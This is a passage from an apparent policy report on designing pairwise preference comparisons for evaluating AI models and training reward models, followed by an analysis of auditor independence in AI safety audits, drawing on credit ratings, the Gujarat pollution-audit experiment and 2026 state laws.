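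Given these variances, if A and D finish with equal scores, the 95% range for A's true win rate against D is 38% to 62% with the chain and 43% to 57% with all pairs.

| Design, 600 comparisons | Largest variance for any pair | Average over the six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| Star (one model against each of the others) | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Ring | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| All pairs | 0.020 | 0.020 |

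The chain does much worse as the number of models grows. With 20 equal models and 1,900 comparisons, the variance of the estimated difference between its two end models is 0.76, compared with 0.04 for any two models when all pairs are compared. A star, which compares every other model with one reference model, gives 0.08 between any two outer models, only twice the all-pairs variance. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved that the error grows with the square root of the resistance. With a fixed number of comparisons per link, their error bound for a line or a ring grows with the square root of the number of models, while the bounds for a star and a random graph stay roughly level.

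A developer with hundreds of models therefore doesn't have to compare every pair. Han and colleagues show that in a well-connected graph where each pair is compared at most once, the resistance between two models depends mainly on how many opponents each has had, so giving every model enough randomly chosen opponents is mostly sufficient to keep resistance low.

Conflict rules can leave few raters eligible to compare models from different developers. Suppose A and B belong to one developer and C and D to another. If 290 comparisons go to A and B, 290 to C and D, and only 20 to B and C, the variance of the estimated difference between A and D is 0.23, more than 11 times that of the all-pairs design. Moving 80 comparisons from the two same-developer pairs to B and C would cut it to 0.07. Whoever assigns the work should therefore save the raters without conflicts for pairs of models from different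 developers.

Weak links can also leave scores undefined. If one group of models wins every comparison against the rest, the best-fitting gap between the two groups' scores is infinite. This can easily happen by chance, since a model that wins 88% of the time has a 53% chance of winning five comparisons out of five.

All pairs is the best of these designs only because the four models are equally strong. If each model instead beats the next one down 88% of the time, A beats D 99.8% of the time, and comparing them directly is almost a waste of money. The variance for the estimated difference between A and D is then 0.14 with the chain, 0.19 with all pairs, and 0.68 if all 600 comparisons are between A and D. A developer that knows roughly how strong its models are should mostly compare models that are next to each other in strength.

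### Choosing pairs as results come in

Developers rarely know the strengths in advance, but they can estimate them from early results and use the estimates to choose the next pairs. This method, called active selection, is most common in training reward models, where the items being compared are thousands of separate answers rather than a few models.

Most of those answers appear in only one comparison, so the graph splits into isolated pairs. The reward model connects these pairs through features the answers share. It turns each answer into a list of numbers and gives each number a weight, so a comparison between two answers about cooking can help predict a preference about travel.

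Uncertainty sampling sends raters the pairs whose predicted win probability is closest to 50%, but it may repeatedly pick the same kind of pair.

D-optimal design takes account of how the pairs differ from each other. Each pair adds to a table called the information matrix, based on the difference between its two answers' features and weighted by p(1 − p). The design chooses the set of pairs that gives this matrix the largest determinant. Suppose we choose ten evenly matched pairs and the features are accuracy and length. If all ten pairs differ only in length, the determinant is zero, because nobody can learn the weight of accuracy from them. Nine pairs that differ in length and one that differs in accuracy give 0.56, and five of each give 1.56.

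Shen and colleagues compared eight methods for selecting comparisons on two datasets, using language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two D-optimal methods performed best and were the most stable. Labels were also more useful when raters could compare answers to different prompts, which gives the developer many more pairs to choose from.

Choosing comparisons for how much information they give overall can waste labels on pairs where the better answer is already clear. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) considers a developer that only needs to know which answer in each pair is better. Suppose the plausible range for one pair's score difference is 0.5 to 2.5, and for another's is −0.2 to 0.4. The first range is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the developer already knows which answer is better. The paper's greedy method picks the second pair,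 because it selects the pair whose range would have to shrink the most to exclude zero.

The greedy method can need far fewer labels if most pairs are easy. With ten unrelated pairs, nine with a score difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1, a method that narrows all the ranges equally needs a number of labels proportional to 10/0.1² = 1,000. The greedy method needs a number proportional to 10 + 1/0.1² = 110.

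Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, choosing 50 pairs at a time and averaging the results over 50 runs. D-optimal design improved quickly and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up later. The greedy method did best throughout, though Zhao and Jun developed it themselves. The dataset was already labeled, so the experiment involved no new raters. New raters might judge close pairs less consistently, as people did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

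Duelling bandit methods address a related problem, in which someone repeatedly picks two options, learns only which one won, and tries to find or use the best option. One such method, Double Thompson Sampling, draws two plausible sets of scores from the current estimates and pairs the top option from each. As the estimates improve, the method compares the strongest options with each other more often.

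### Where random pairing does as well

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on the same prompts. For each prompt, a pool of 30 language models wrote answers, and each method chose one pair. A language model judged the pair by scoring both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The researchers used the labels to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a chatbot. The table gives the improvement over the untrained starting model on standard tests.

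| How the pair was chosen | Reward model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain pair | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB: a cautious favourite and its closest rival | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| DRTS: a probable best and a probable worst | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB: the largest plausible gap | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for chatbots as noise. By that standard, random pairing beat Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB on reward models, tied with InfoMax, and beat all three bandit methods on chatbots. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB found good answers, as designed, but then compared two good answers with each other, which left little contrast to learn from.

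The two methods designed to find large gaps, both created for the paper, did best. They produced a better chatbot with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random pairs did with 60,000. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match a full dataset collected without active selection.

Evenly matched pairs carry the most information when the goal is to measure the gap between two particular models. A reward model, however, has to learn the weights of features, and comparing two answers with identical features provides no information about any weight. With a single feature, the information about its weight is proportional to d² × p(1 − p), where d is the score difference and p is the probability that the better answer wins. This product is 0.20 when d is 1, peaks at 0.44 when d is 2.4, and falls to 0.17 when d is 5. At the peak, the better answer wins about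 92% of the time. Real reward models have thousands of features, so this figure is only a guide, but it is consistent with Shen and colleagues' advice to choose pairs with moderate differences.

However, looking for large gaps doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of their own answers, labeled by automated judges. Its active method chose prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest estimated gap. This gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

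Active selection helped mainly with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, training on random pairs lowered this model's average accuracy on general tests by 9.6 points because some runs went badly wrong, while training on actively selected pairs barely changed it.

The two studies' results may differ because of where the answers came from. Thirty different models produce answers of widely varying quality to the same prompt, so a selection method can find pairs with large gaps. A single model's answers are more alike, and a random pair may be nearly as useful as the best one. A developer could check how much its candidate answers vary before adopting a complicated selection method. The extra computing time would matter less with human raters, because their labels cost far more than a machine's. However, neither study used human raters, so it is uncertain how well either result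 would apply to them.

Active selection also makes the dataset unrepresentative. A developer can't estimate how often one model beats another on ordinary prompts from pairs chosen because they were close. Error bars can be wrong too, since many formulas for them assume that earlier results did not influence which pairs came next. One of Zhao and Jun's methods deals with this by collecting fresh labels for all the chosen pairs at the end. It would be cheaper to spend part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, on randomly chosen pairs and use only those labels for measurement.

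### Unequal sampling on a public leaderboard

LMArena, which runs the voting site Chatbot Arena, has to decide how often each model appears. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta appeared far more often than others. The researchers asked the organisers about this in November 2024. In December, the organisers published a policy in which they promised a consistent sampling rate across models. The researchers still noticed disparities, though they describe these observations as anecdotal, and then began a systematic study.

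More votes make a model's score more precise without raising its expected value. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means winning 10 times out of 11. A model with 400 votes against evenly matched opponents whose scores are well measured has a standard error of about 17 points, compared with about 5.5 points for 4,000 votes. With only 400 votes, a developer may not be able to tell whether its latest change helped.

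Extra appearances also give a developer more examples of what visitors ask and prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that access to the site's data can considerably improve a model's results there.

The paper's other main criticism is that some developers could privately test many versions at once and did not have to publish them all. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions, each gets 400 votes, and the site publishes only the highest score. Luck alone would make that score about 27 points too high on average. With 4,000 votes each, the excess would be about 8 points. New votes after the release would gradually correct the score if the site kept sampling the model.

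LMArena replied publicly that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that all developers were welcome to submit more models, and that one developer's choice to run more tests did not mean another was treated unfairly. This answers the complaint about private tests only if every developer knew about the option. The reply also does not settle how often the site should show each model.

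Unequal sampling can be reasonable. A new model needs votes quickly, and ranking two models with similar scores takes more comparisons than ranking two with very different scores. The site could publish a sampling rule based on each score's uncertainty and apply it to every model, whoever made it. Outsiders could then check each model's vote count against the rule.

In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, a study of speech systems for ten Indian languages, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more comparisons for some systems than others, largely because the systems support different numbers of languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS, which supports all ten, was in 46,023 comparisons and had a margin of error of 3 points. Speech 2.8 HD, which supports two, was in 7,834 and had a margin of 6 points. Its overall score covers only those two languages, and the wider margin of error doesn't account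 for the other eight.

### Giving each rater a reliability

The basic Bradley–Terry model treats every rater alike. A developer can add a reliability γ for each rater, so that

P(rater prefers i to j) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

A rater with γ = 1 follows the common scores, and one with γ = 0 guesses at random. When the common scores give one answer an 88% chance, a rater with γ = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time. The information in a close comparison is proportional to γ², so this rater needs four close comparisons to provide as much information as one from a rater with γ = 1.

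The assigner can use this in the matching program by scoring each possible match of a rater to a pair as γ² × p(1 − p). The program then assigns the most reliable raters to the closest pairs, within their load limits, and gives less reliable raters pairs with clearer winners. Zhao and Jun cite a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues that combines D-optimal selection with estimates of each labeller's expertise.

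Like any measure of rater quality, these estimates need overlap between raters. They also assume that all raters are trying to report the same ranking. Suppose 70% of raters like short answers and 30% like long ones. The program will give the second group a low reliability, or a negative one if the formula allows it. A negative value reverses a rater's votes, so choosing a long answer would count as support for short ones. A developer should at least forbid negative values and check whether the raters with low values agree with each other, since raters who share a preference will agree and careless raters won't.

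### Quotas for raters and variety in answers

A developer that wants to learn about several groups can set a quota for each. Reweighting the results afterwards is also possible, but it wastes judgements. Suppose two countries should count equally and the developer collects 900 judgements from one and 100 from the other. The reweighted average is only as precise as one from 360 judgements split evenly between them.

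PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Kirk and colleagues, and Community Alignment, the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, both used raters recruited for balance. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with each country's sample balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

Its designers found that recruiting varied raters isn't enough if the answers they compare are all alike. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, some written to express opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reason. People's choices varied widely in every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression.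 Those answers matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed.

If someone who has lost a relative wants a religious answer but all four on offer are secular, their choice can't show that preference. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the ordinary way included one that leaned towards tradition, and 30% included one that prioritized economic and physical security. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

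Four common training methods failed to learn the neglected preferences from PRISM's original answers, even though those answers came from 21 models. All four did much better with the deliberately varied answers. A language model sorted the answers by the values they expressed and was right on 80% to 91% of a labelled test set, so the shares are approximate. The gap between 15% and 60% is still too large for sorting errors to explain.

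A developer therefore has to plan the pairs and the quotas together. To measure each difference between groups, it needs pairs of answers that differ in that respect and enough eligible raters from each group to judge them.

### One pooled score or several

After collecting preferences from different groups, a developer can fit one score per model or separate scores for each group. With a single score, the quota of raters from each group can determine which model wins. Suppose one group makes up 60% of raters and prefers model A to model B 90% of the time, while the other prefers A only 20% of the time. Together they choose A in 62% of comparisons, which matches neither group's preferences. If the second group made up 60% of raters instead, A's share would fall to 48% and B would win, even though neither group's preferences had changed.

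Pooling can also hide a cycle in majority preferences. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank the AI models differently, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three AI models the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

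Pooling is practical because a developer often has to release one model to everyone and needs a way to choose it. A pooled score also uses all the data. Dividing a budget equally among five countries makes each country's standard error more than twice that of the pooled score, so small groups may appear to differ only because of noise. Even with separate scores, the developer must still decide what to do when the groups disagree.

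In the speech study, a pooled ranking describes Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS and Indic F5 well, because Gemini came first in nine of the ten languages and almost tied for first in Marathi, while Indic F5 was at or near the bottom in all ten. ElevenLabs v3, Sonic 3 and Bulbul v3 Beta changed places from language to language, so their pooled order would be a poor guide for someone who needs a Tamil system. The best course is to publish the pooled score alongside the group scores, state the weights, and test whether plausible changes to the weights would change the winner.

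### How many raters a stable ranking took

Anand and colleagues had 1,915 native speakers make more than 120,000 comparisons of seven speech systems. Raters first had to pass a listening test and explain their choices. They then heard two unnamed recordings of the same sentence and chose one, or answered "both good" or "both bad". The software locked that choice before raters answered questions about details such as pronunciation and background noise, so they could not revise their overall verdict to fit those answers.

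To see how few raters would have been enough, the researchers drew subsets of raters and compared each subset's ranking of the systems with the ranking from all raters. Reaching a rank correlation of at least 0.95, where 1 means an identical order, took about 200 raters with five systems and about 100 with seven.

The larger set of systems needed fewer raters because the correlation target is easier to meet with more systems. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90 among five systems, which misses the target, but only to 0.96 among seven, which meets it. Two of the seven were statistically tied in the full ranking, so their order was partly due to chance.

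With 200 raters, the ranking also needed about 1,000 different sentences for five or seven systems and about 500 for three. Adding more sentences mostly narrowed the margins of error without changing the order.

These figures are a useful starting point but not a general rule. Raters made about 63 comparisons each on average, so 200 raters would supply roughly 12,600. Split across ten languages, that would be 20 raters per language, which may be too few for a ranking in each. The average 95% interval was still about 17 points wide with 200 raters and five systems, and about 21 points wide with 100 raters and seven systems, so similarly rated systems remained hard to separate. The subsets also came from the same pool of raters as the full ranking, 94% of whom were 40 or younger, so even a perfectly stable ranking might not match what older listeners prefer.

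### How much repetition preference datasets contain

Early preference training rarely had more than one person label the same comparison. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and to save money it had most comparisons labelled by just one contractor each. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but they all reflect one person's taste on one occasion. They also aren't independent, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

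Newer datasets repeat judgements in different ways. NVIDIA collected three to five judgements on every pair, then used the agreement among them to filter its labels. In one part of Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers. Researchers can study disagreement on those sets without paying for ten judgements on every set. The dataset also includes written explanations for 44% of its judgements. These can help show whether two people disagreed about the facts or wanted different things.

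The speech study has about 22 comparisons per sentence, but they are spread over as many as 21 pairs of systems, so two people seldom judged the same recordings. A typical pair of systems, however, has thousands of comparisons across sentences. That suits a leaderboard, where the developer wants each system's average over many sentences. It would be a poor way to find out whether listeners disagree about a particular recording.

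Melikidze and colleagues' method uses a language model to make one comparison per prompt. A developer that replaced the model with people would have to decide whether to pay for a second opinion on each pair or for a comparison of a new pair. For training, it is often better to spend the money on new pairs, as long as several raters compare a random sample of them so that the developer can still measure the raters' quality.

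## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Raters judge many items for whoever runs the project, and they are unlikely to lose work over a single low grade. An external auditor, however, delivers one verdict to one client, and that client usually decides whether to hire the auditor again.

AEF-1 bars fees that depend on the result, but an auditor paid a fixed fee still has a reason to please the client. Suppose an auditor charges a fixed $500,000 a year, makes a profit of $100,000 on each audit, and hopes to keep the client for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor an expected $200,000 in future profit, twice the profit from the audit itself. If someone exposed a false report, the auditor might lose $2 million in other business, but at a 2% chance of exposure, the expected loss is only $40,000. The chance of exposure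 would have to exceed 10% for an honest report to be more profitable.

Few auditors would consciously make this calculation. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

Auditing can also become more lenient without anyone slanting a report. Suppose ten honest auditors differ in how much risk they consider acceptable. If developers keep rehiring only the three who accept the most risk, the other seven run out of work, and the remaining audits all apply the more lenient standards.

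### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold bundles of loans to investors, and they chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that graded the bundles for safety. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if someone at an agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. Government certification alone did not keep the agencies strict. Penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers at once.

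Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest that incentives contributed to bad ratings, though some of those ratings may have been honest mistakes about the housing market. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side. The size of the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by the companies and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

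In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge banks up front. An agency could then collect its fee even if the bank disliked the rating, but the bank could still take its next bundle to another agency.

A bad auditor sometimes loses its reputation and its clients, as Arthur Andersen did after Enron collapsed. Since then, according to Scholl, governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Regulators could face the same difficulty with AI auditors because there are also few of them.

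Scholl expects AI customers to push less for strict audits than building buyers do for strict fire codes. Building buyers usually want strict codes because they don't want their own property to burn down. Some AI customers might prefer a developer with a lenient auditor, since other people would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a 1996 court order, plants with high pollution potential must get an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

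On paper, this system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

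In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They divided 473 plants at random, leaving 240 to hire auditors as before. For the other 233, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the work and left a small profit.
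- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% were above it in the repeat readings. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

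| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to repeat readings | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

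About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

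### Which part of the package worked

The experiment gives strong evidence that the whole package made auditors more truthful. It doesn't show how much random assignment, the central pool and the repeat readings each contributed, because the same plants got all three. Testing each one separately would have required many more plants.

The evidence about accuracy pay and repeated readings is weaker. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the plants with assigned auditors, and there was no similar rise elsewhere. Because this compares one year with another, crediting the new pay assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Auditors who recently had a reading repeated at an ordinary plant also became more accurate at ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised that checks could now happen there too.

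Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Without random assignment, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient, even if somebody checked their readings. An assigned auditor would also have a reason to invent the numbers if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, so a government that copied only the central pool would have little evidence that it would work.

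The money in the pool also came from funds raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether plants would have accepted a levy or how hard they would have lobbied to keep it small.

### Why AI is a harder case

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year and 34 in the second, and they served hundreds of plants. AI has a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide and a handful of frontier developers. After excluding auditors with conflicts or without the right skills, a regulator might have three left for a given developer. If it drew one at random each year, each auditor would return every three years on average. The developer couldn't refuse a returning auditor, but the auditor's staff might still hope for jobs at the developer.

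Pollution readings are also much easier to check than AI audit results. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology. Two AI auditors may get different results because they used different prompts, settings or slightly different versions of a model. Brundage and colleagues report that small differences in method, and even the timing of requests, can change results substantially, and that auditors often leave out details needed to repeat the work. A regulator would at least have to make the developer keep an unchanged copy of the model for the repeat test.

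Suppose two honest teams would disagree on 20% of their findings. Paying auditors to match a repeat test would then punish some honest work and encourage everyone to copy the repeat team's method. The direction of the disagreements is a more useful sign of leniency. An honest auditor's finding should be the more favourable to the developer in about half of the disagreements, and a lenient auditor's in more than half. An honest auditor would be the more favourable in 15 or more of 20 disagreements only about 2% of the time. But getting 20 disagreements would require about 100 repeated findings, which could take several years of audits. The test also assumes that the second team isn't unusually strict.

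Some audit findings are more like pollution readings. For example, a second team can check whether a filter was switched on, or whether the company tested a model before employees began using it. A regulator could recheck a random fifth of such findings, much as in Gujarat. A judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable would be harder to check.

The factories also faced clear limits and a regulator with the power to penalise them. In the year before the study, it had cut off electricity or other utilities to about 10% of the plants. According to Brundage and colleagues, the criteria for passing an AI evaluation are often unstated. Even an honest audit may change little if nobody has defined what counts as failure, or if nobody can penalise a developer that fails.

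### Keeping the developer's choice

Letting developers choose their own auditors has practical advantages. An audit can begin quickly, before a planned release, and no regulator has to understand every speciality first. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can supply expertise that a developer lacks, and the developer is often the first to know what expertise it needs. It may also share more confidential information with auditors it already trusts.

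Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Developers and evaluators currently negotiate a separate, confidential contract for each engagement. If every contract gave the auditor the same access, time and right to publish, a developer would gain nothing by picking the auditor who demanded least.

A developer could still pick the auditor least worried about its models. A fixed term that the developer can't renew or cut short would give the auditor less reason to be lenient, because it would have no further work from that client to protect. But other developers can read the report and avoid a harsh auditor, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reporting. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also want auditors' access to be as secure as their finances, whatever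 the auditors find.

Several recent proposals would have the government set safety goals and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their tests faster than legislatures can rewrite laws. Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay these organisations, which gives them a financial reason to keep standards low. The history of credit rating agencies supports this objection, since they were also licensed, competed with each other and were paid by the companies they graded.

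### Assigning auditors from a licensed pool

A regulator could instead license auditors and assign one to each developer. This is closest to what worked in Gujarat, because a reputation for leniency would no longer attract clients.

Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the reward for auditing well. Supporters of IVOs count on competition to improve the science of testing, and an auditor that is assigned work by lottery has less reason to invent a better test. He doesn't think this objection makes the competitive version sound, because without random assignment he expects auditors to do the legal minimum as quickly and cheaply as they can.

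The regulator could keep some competition by giving more work to auditors whose findings others can reproduce. Auditors would then compete on accuracy rather than on pleasing developers. This requires reliable repeat tests, so it may suit factual findings better than broad judgements of risk.

A regulator could assign auditors partly at random and still take expertise into account, so that biologists aren't sent to assess a company's computer security. It could use the method devised for assigning conference referees, which matches by expertise but caps the probability of any particular pairing. With only three eligible auditors, the cap can't go below one third.

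A small pool of auditors also makes discipline harder. The Institute for Law and AI reports that Connecticut passed a law this year creating a pilot scheme with at most five approved IVOs. Removing one of five would take away a fifth of the market, perhaps including its only specialist in some field. A regulator might therefore prefer to suspend an auditor temporarily, or ban it from one kind of work, rather than remove it altogether.

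### A levy or a public fund

Developers could pay a levy into a common fund that pays the auditors. The cost would be modest at first. Auditing six developers once a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the most basic audits. The fund could also pay for work that benefits every auditor, such as secure computers and shared tests.

However, a fund changes very little if developers still choose who receives its money. Duflo and colleagues say of their own experiment that central payment without random assignment would have left plants with a reason to shop for favourable auditors. Auditors also have to please the fund's managers, and a government that disliked an auditor's findings could cut the next year's budget. A levy set by a formula for several years ahead would be harder to use as a threat than an annual grant.

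### Government testers

Government employees don't need repeat business from a developer, and they may know classified facts about weapons that private auditors can't see. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the American and British government AI institutes as examples of deeper access than most outsiders get. In an executive order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked developers for about a month of access before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The period was 90 days in an earlier draft.

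Governments may not be able to hire enough experts, and Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments for skill, staff and speed. Secrecy is another problem. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the voluntary framework that supports the June order. If the testing rules stay confidential, outsiders can't judge what a government review covered.

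A government may also have a stake in the result, because it wants to use the model or wants its country's companies to stay ahead. Scholl doubts that separating technical findings from political decisions protects the findings, and notes that good evidence has not kept vaccines out of politics.

### Insurers who would have to pay

The Institute for Law and AI prefers requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger loses money when it pays for the harm, so it has a reason to hire strict auditors. Developers would still look for the cheapest policy, but a careless insurer would bear some of the cost of its mistake, unlike a lenient auditor who has already been paid.

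Having the insurer pay for audits works only for losses that the insurer would have to cover. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $500 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $5 million. An audit that leads to changes halving the risk would save the insurer $2.5 million and society as a whole $50 million. The insurer would pay $500,000 for that audit but not $5 million, even though the audit would be worth $50 million to society.

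Raising the limit helps until the loss is large enough to bankrupt the insurer, which then has no more money to lose. Insurers also have little history for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. They could exclude such events from the policy, so a law would have to specify which harms the insurance must cover. Insurance looks more promising for frequent, moderate losses, such as damage from faulty code, than for the disasters that most frontier audits are about.

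These arrangements can be combined, with a levy funding auditors whom a regulator assigns and a government laboratory repeating a sample of their tests. That would reproduce most of the Gujarat package, and a developer could still hire other auditors for advice. The repeat tests would be the weakest part, so it would make sense to start with findings that two teams can check in the same way.

### What the rules required in October 2026

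Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks, and they appoint the evaluators themselves. They can skip the independent evaluation if they search and find nobody qualified, or if the model is about as safe as one already assessed. Brundage and colleagues note that the Code sets criteria for that comparison.

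Illinois has gone further than any other American state. SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with the law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the auditor may charge for the work as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the developer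 must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

This leaves the auditor's incentive to win next year's audit in place. The developer also writes much of the standard it is audited against. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits test whether companies follow their own published safety frameworks. A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that had made specific promises. New York's legislature originally passed a similar audit requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. New York and California require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

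California's governor signed two bills about auditors on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires developers to hire one. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving them. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The IVO must also be free of the company's control.

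Under an earlier version of the bill, if someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The Institute for Law and AI says that SB 813 failed, but the bill became law without this protection. A court may now consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore have less reason to shop for an easy certificate, but they also have less reason to seek certification at all.

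The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting the audits it covers, and anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. Auditors may not take on work if they have a tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Earlier drafts would have banned them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, or from taking a job there within 12 months after the audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the final version bans seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as it ends.

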